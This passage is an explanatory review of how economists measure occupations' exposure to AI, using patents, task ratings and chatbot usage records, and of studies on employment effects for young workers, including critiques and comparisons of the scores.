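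Steele and Cruz suggest that differences in how easily products can be patented may explain an odd pattern in Webb's scores, which are high for physical and scientific jobs and fairly low for everything else. In their comparison, wastewater treatment operators have the highest score, followed by civil engineering technicians. They point out that robots and scientific tools are better suited to patenting than "wrappers", products that put an existing language model behind a new interface, which are often hard to patent. This explanation is plausible, but Webb's patents stop in October 2017, so the scores would have missed wrappers even if they were easy to patent.

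The delay between a patent and its use varies too. Someone has to build, sell and install a new factory machine, so patents from ten years ago may still indicate what factories are buying now. Language models spread much faster because people needed only a web browser. ChatGPT came out in November 2022. By spring 2025, according to an Anthropic study that Steele and Cruz cite, people were using the company's chatbot, Claude, for at least a quarter of the tasks in 36 percent of US occupations. Patent data can trail actual use of a product like this because patents are published with a delay.

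### The case of the proofreaders

Septiandri and colleagues, using patents from 2015 to 2022, ranked proofreaders among the 20 occupations that AI affects least. More recent evidence about language models suggests the opposite. Morningstar's *Even OpenAI's top economist thinks the AI job apocalypse is overstated* lists editing, data entry and bookkeeping among the riskiest areas in an OpenAI analysis from April 2026. Editors and proofreaders are separate occupations in O*NET, but both correct text, which people now often ask chatbots to do. Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026), in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, report that OpenAI's researchers classified more than 15 percent of ChatGPT conversations as "Edit written materials or documents".

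The age of the patents is probably not the whole explanation, because software that checks spelling and grammar is decades old. There could also have been patents fairly similar to proofreading tasks that still fell short of Septiandri and colleagues' cut-off.

Scores made for language models also go out of date. The most widely used ones date from 2023, and Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026) note in *Who Counts as Exposed?* that economists still use them to study employment in 2026. The AI company Cohere (2026) warns that a fixed score describes particular AI systems at one moment. But researchers can update these scores faster than patent scores, because they can rerun the ratings whenever a better model appears instead of waiting for inventors to file patents and patent offices to publish them.

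### Scores built from ratings and from use

Felten, Raj and Seamans, whose score Acemoglu and colleagues used, began with ten AI applications that were improving quickly, such as translation, image recognition and reading comprehension. They asked 2,000 online workers whether people could use these applications for each of 52 abilities listed in O*NET. An occupation's score combines the answers, giving more weight to the abilities that matter most in the job. Genetic counsellors and financial examiners score highest. A high score means AI is relevant to the abilities a job requires, which could help or harm the worker.

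Tyna Eloundou and co-authors (2024) asked whether a language model could halve the time a task takes without lowering the quality. GPT-4 and human raters went through 19,265 O*NET tasks. As Mouchel and colleagues set out, each task gets a value called β:

β = 1 if a language model can do this by itself, 0.5 if it also needs other software or the ability to interpret images, and 0 if it cannot

Halving the time a task takes could let an employer cut staff or let each worker produce twice as much, so β doesn't distinguish replacement from augmentation. Eloundou and co-authors also had GPT-4 rate how fully a language model could automate each task. Steele and Cruz report that this rating correlates with β at about 0.94. The rating therefore adds very little information about which exposed tasks AI would take over completely.

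Massenkoff and McCrory (2026), at Anthropic, combined β with records of what people use Claude for. A task scores zero if it has fewer than 100 work-related uses in their data, or if its β is below 0.5. Otherwise its score is:

task score = 0.5 + 0.5 × share of uses that automate the task

An occupation's score is then the average over its tasks, weighted by an estimate of the time each takes. The formula gives augmentation half the weight of automation, but the total doesn't show how much of each went into it. Suppose that people in one occupation spend 40 percent of their time on tasks that Claude always automates, and people in another spend 80 percent on tasks that it only augments. If Claude does nothing else in either job, both occupations score 0.4.

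*Global Automation Atlas* (Garg, Crosta and Baier, 2026) used a language model to assess 18,797 tasks in 124 countries for exposure to all kinds of automation, not just AI. The model also classified each exposed task by whether technology would mainly substitute for workers, mainly augment them, or could plausibly do either. Across all countries, about 54 percent of exposed tasks fell into the "either" category, 37 percent under substitution and 9 percent under augmentation. The "either" category was for tasks where the outcome depends mostly on workers' abilities and how managers organise the work, so for more than half of exposed tasks, the task description was not enough to determine whether technology would replace or augment workers.

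The share for augmentation is small partly because of how Garg and colleagues defined exposure. They counted a task as exposed only if technology could noticeably reduce the human labour it needs. Tasks where a tool helped the worker without saving much labour went into a separate "assistive" group, which contains another 24 percent of all judgments. Many economists would call that kind of help augmentation.

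### How far do the scores agree?

Webb's AI score is only weakly correlated with the newer ones. Garg and colleagues compared their overall exposure score, an average across countries weighted by economic output, with several others. Its correlation with Webb's AI score was 0.14, which means that one score accounts for about 2 percent of the variation in the other. The correlation was 0.31 with Felten, Raj and Seamans's score and 0.41 with one of Eloundou and co-authors' scores.

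These comparisons are a little unfair, because the Atlas score covers every kind of automation. For the United States, Garg and colleagues also compared some of the scores with the part of the Atlas that measures the same kind of technology. The agreement was much better:

| Score | Correlation with all Atlas exposure | Closest part of the Atlas | Correlation with that part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eloundou and co-authors | 0.22 | Predicting, classifying and transforming information | 0.78 |
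| Felten, Raj and Seamans | 0.10 | Tasks where AI is essential to the automation | 0.61 |
| Webb's robot score | 0.05 | Physical work by machines | 0.72 |

The last row is encouraging for patents, because Webb's robot score uses the same word-matching method as the AI score and agrees well with a language model's judgments made years later. The method therefore seems to work for patents on machines with an obvious physical use. Webb's software score did worse, with a correlation of −0.33 with the Atlas measure of software-like automation and +0.37 with physical work by machines. Garg and colleagues explain that software patents often describe systems for controlling industrial equipment. If so, some of the job losses that Webb associated with software between 1980 and 2010 may have had more to do with factory machinery than with office programs.

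Steele and Cruz compared seven measures, including their own, built from records of Claude and ChatGPT use. They found that Webb's AI score, the older score of suitability for machine learning, and Frey and Osborne's 2017 estimate of which jobs computers could automate had very little in common with each other or with the newer scores. Measures with similar inputs agreed most. Steele and Cruz's score has a correlation of 0.89 with Massenkoff and McCrory's, but both use Claude data from 2025. Eloundou's and Felten's scores also agree fairly well, though Yu (2026), in *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous?*, cautions that both rely on O*NET and so are not fully independent. If O*NET describes a job badly, both scores can be wrong in the same way.

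People who agree about what AI can do may still count very different numbers of exposed workers. The β measure gives a score of 0.5 to tasks where a language model needs extra software or vision. Mouchel and colleagues varied this score and, using the original GPT-4 ratings, counted the Americans in occupations with an average score above 0.5. They found 5.5 million exposed workers when these tasks score 0, 36.2 million when they score 0.5, and 74.1 million when they score 1. They say no data can settle which score is right, because that depends on whether the measure is meant to describe AI now or AI after companies have built the missing software.

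They also had seven newer language models re-rate the tasks using news articles, research abstracts and information about each workplace, then adjusted the ratings to bring them closer to actual Claude use. The average score for court reporters fell from 0.96 to 0.21, while the score for paralegals rose from 0.53 to 0.86. The choice of version could therefore affect a paralegal's decision about whether to retrain.

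Comparing the scores with how workers use AI is a more useful test. Bick and colleagues surveyed about 5,000 American adults in each of four rounds between August 2025 and May 2026. They showed workers the ten most important tasks for their occupation and asked which ones they did and which they used generative AI for. Four existing scores, including Webb's, explained between 5 and 53 percent of the variation in use across occupations. Clerical workers used AI less than the scores predicted, perhaps because of privacy rules or modest technical skills. People with a lot of freedom in their jobs often used it more.

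Bick and colleagues describe adoption as "widespread but shallow". In four out of five occupations, more than 20 percent of workers used generative AI, but no more than 70 percent used it for any task. Two people in the same occupation can therefore have the same exposure score even though one uses AI every day and the other never does. The survey asked workers whether AI helped with a task, so it can't show whether their employer will need fewer of them. It would also miss a task that a company had already automated entirely, because nobody would be left in that job to report it.

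### Can conversations with chatbots settle the matter?

Records of use have an obvious advantage over patents, since they show what people ask AI to do. The Anthropic Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude, goes further and classifies how they share the work with it. Steele and Cruz describe its five categories:

| Pattern | What the user does | Anthropic's label |
|---|---|---|
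| Directive | Gives Claude a task to complete on its own | Automation |
| Feedback loop | Gives Claude a task and makes small corrections | Automation |
| Iteration | Refines a piece of work together with Claude | Augmentation |
| Learning | Asks Claude to explain something | Augmentation |
| Validation | Asks Claude to criticise or edit the user's own work | Augmentation |

Steele and Cruz counted about 40 percent of queries to the ordinary Claude apps in August 2025 as automation, compared with 70 percent of queries through Anthropic's programming interface, which companies mainly use to build Claude into their own systems. Most individual tasks had similar numbers of automated and augmented queries, so they found the distinction useful only for the few tasks that lean strongly one way. The tasks that leaned most towards augmentation were mainly in teaching, counselling and scholarly writing.

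These labels describe a conversation, and the effect on a worker can be the opposite of what the label suggests. When a translator asks Claude for a complete draft and then revises it, the conversation counts as automation, but the translator can still gain if demand for translation grows enough. If a novelist asks Claude to correct the grammar in a finished chapter, the conversation counts as augmentation because Claude is helping the novelist with their own work. But proofreaders used to be paid to do this, and the conversation doesn't show the effect on them.

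Conversations are also hard to link to occupations because, as Bick and colleagues point out, classifiers usually have the text but not the user's job. A lawyer who edits a brief and a scientist who edits a paper are doing parts of two different O*NET tasks, but a classifier is likely to put both under the general task of editing documents. Only 2.4 percent of workers are in occupations for which O*NET lists that task, yet more than 15 percent of ChatGPT conversations were assigned to it. The ten most common tasks account for 46 to 61 percent of use in the chat records of three companies, but only 22 percent in the survey.

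The chat logs are also inconsistent with each other. Bick and colleagues compared their survey with data from Claude, ChatGPT and Microsoft Copilot, and the correlation between any two of the four sources was below 0.4. They conclude that occupation scores based on chat logs are probably inaccurate. The logs can still show which basic activities, such as writing, people use AI for most.

### The gap for young workers

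*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) is the best-known attempt to connect AI use with employment. It uses records for millions of American workers from the payroll company ADP and ranks occupations by exposure scores such as Eloundou and co-authors'. The study found no widespread job losses across the economy, but employment of people aged 22 to 25 in exposed occupations fell behind that of people the same age in less exposed ones. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap.

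The gap has since widened from 15 percent in July 2025 to 19 percent in June 2026 on the same measure, according to a summary of the August 2026 revision, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026). The 16 percent figure from the November 2025 version is not directly comparable because it was adjusted for changes affecting whole firms. The 19 percent compares employment in more and less exposed occupations; it is not the share of these young people who lost their jobs to AI. Since November 2022, employment in this age group has fallen by about 11 percent in the more exposed occupations and grown by about 10 percent in the less exposed ones. If both groups had started with 100 workers, they would now have 89 and 110, and 89 is 19 percent less than 110. Most of the adjustment has come from employers hiring fewer young people, not from more of them leaving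 or losing their jobs.

The declines are concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to automate tasks. Where they mostly use it to complement their own work, employment is flat or rising, especially for experienced workers. This suggests that labels from chat records are somewhat informative about what happens to jobs, even though the label for a single conversation can mislead. But the labels don't account for age. Two people in the same occupation have the same exposure score, even though the younger one has so far been much more likely to miss out on a job.

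Brynjolfsson and colleagues think this may be because AI is good at reproducing written knowledge, which new graduates learn from textbooks, and worse at what people learn from experience. They found that employment fell for young workers in occupations that rely on written knowledge and grew for experienced workers in occupations that rely more on practice.

Critics have proposed remote work as another explanation for the fall in entry-level employment, because junior staff are harder to train when their colleagues work from home. According to Steele and Cruz, Lambert and Schindler (2026) studied job postings and new hires in four countries and found that remote work explained the fall better than AI did. The two explanations are hard to separate because jobs that people can do remotely tend to be jobs that generative AI can do, with a correlation of 0.7 in Lambert and Schindler's data.

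Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that the gap remains when they control for remote work and rising interest rates, and when they leave out technology companies. They also acknowledge serious weaknesses. The gap shrinks when they account for education, some of the divergence began before generative AI was in wide use, and the gap is larger in the ADP data than in national surveys. Estimates that adjust for overall hiring at each firm have also become more sensitive to how the researchers set up the calculation. They therefore present their results as early signs, not as estimates of what AI has caused.

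Some other studies support the payroll study's finding, but not all do. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators June 2026 Update* (2026) reports that Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger found a similar fall in junior employment, and SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute, says that researchers have found similar effects on the hiring of young people in the United States and Britain. Eckhardt and Goldschlag compared unemployment among more and less exposed workers of all ages. According to *AI and jobs, again*, on the economics blog Noahpinion, they found no detectable difference on three of five exposure measures, and a difference of only 0.2 or 0.3 percentage points on the other two. Their result doesn't contradict the payroll study, because a decline limited to people in their early twenties could easily disappear in an average over all workers.

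A study of nearly 22,000 companies by the payments company Ramp and the data company Revelio Labs found a more positive result. Steele and Cruz report that the third of companies that spent most on AI increased their headcount by 10.2 percent over the next two years, mainly through entry-level jobs. They doubt that AI caused the growth, because these companies spent an average of only $33 a month per employee on it.

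### Adding demand and the need for a person

Richmond (2026), in *The AI jobs transition framework*, a report for OpenAI, accepts that exposure cannot predict on its own what happens to a job. The framework adds two questions: whether the work still needs a person, and whether customers would buy much more of it if it became cheaper. A person may be necessary because the law requires someone to take responsibility, because customers value a human relationship, or because the work is physical. Richmond divides 921 American occupations into four groups:

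| Group | Share of jobs | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| High automation risk | 18% | AI can do much of the work, the need for a person is weak, and demand would probably not grow enough |
| Will reorganise | 24% | AI can do much of the work and a person is still needed, but demand would not grow enough to keep everyone employed |
| Could grow | 12% | AI can do much of the work, and lower costs would bring in enough new demand |
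| Less immediate change | 46% | AI can do less of the work, or the likely result is unclear |

Court reporters, who record what people say in court, are among the five most exposed occupations on some measures, but in most places the law still requires a human to certify the transcript. A job can also shrink even when people remain essential to it. If AI let each lawyer handle 25 percent more cases, and lower fees brought in only 10 percent more cases overall, law firms would need 12 percent fewer lawyers, even though every case would still have a lawyer.

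This is closer to what economists need than an exposure score, because it includes the demand for a worker's output, which can't be learned from a patent or a conversation. But a language model estimated most of the new information. Richmond had GPT-5.4 judge whether each occupation needs a person and how much more of its output customers would buy if the price fell by 10 percent. For teachers, GPT-5.4's estimates of demand elasticity were between −0.3 and −0.45, while Richmond cites a published estimate of −0.72 for teachers in Wisconsin. Errors of this size could move an occupation from one group to another. Richmond calls the elasticities rough indicators and says the groups are not forecasts of job losses.

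Richmond also compared the groups with records of ChatGPT use, and found that people used it about three times as much for work in the high-risk jobs as in jobs facing less immediate pressure. This shows that AI is already relevant to the high-risk jobs, but not that it is replacing workers. Translators would also use ChatGPT a lot if it had made them faster and busier. The data cover consumer accounts, so if a company replaced its customer service staff with its own automated system, the data would not include that system's work.
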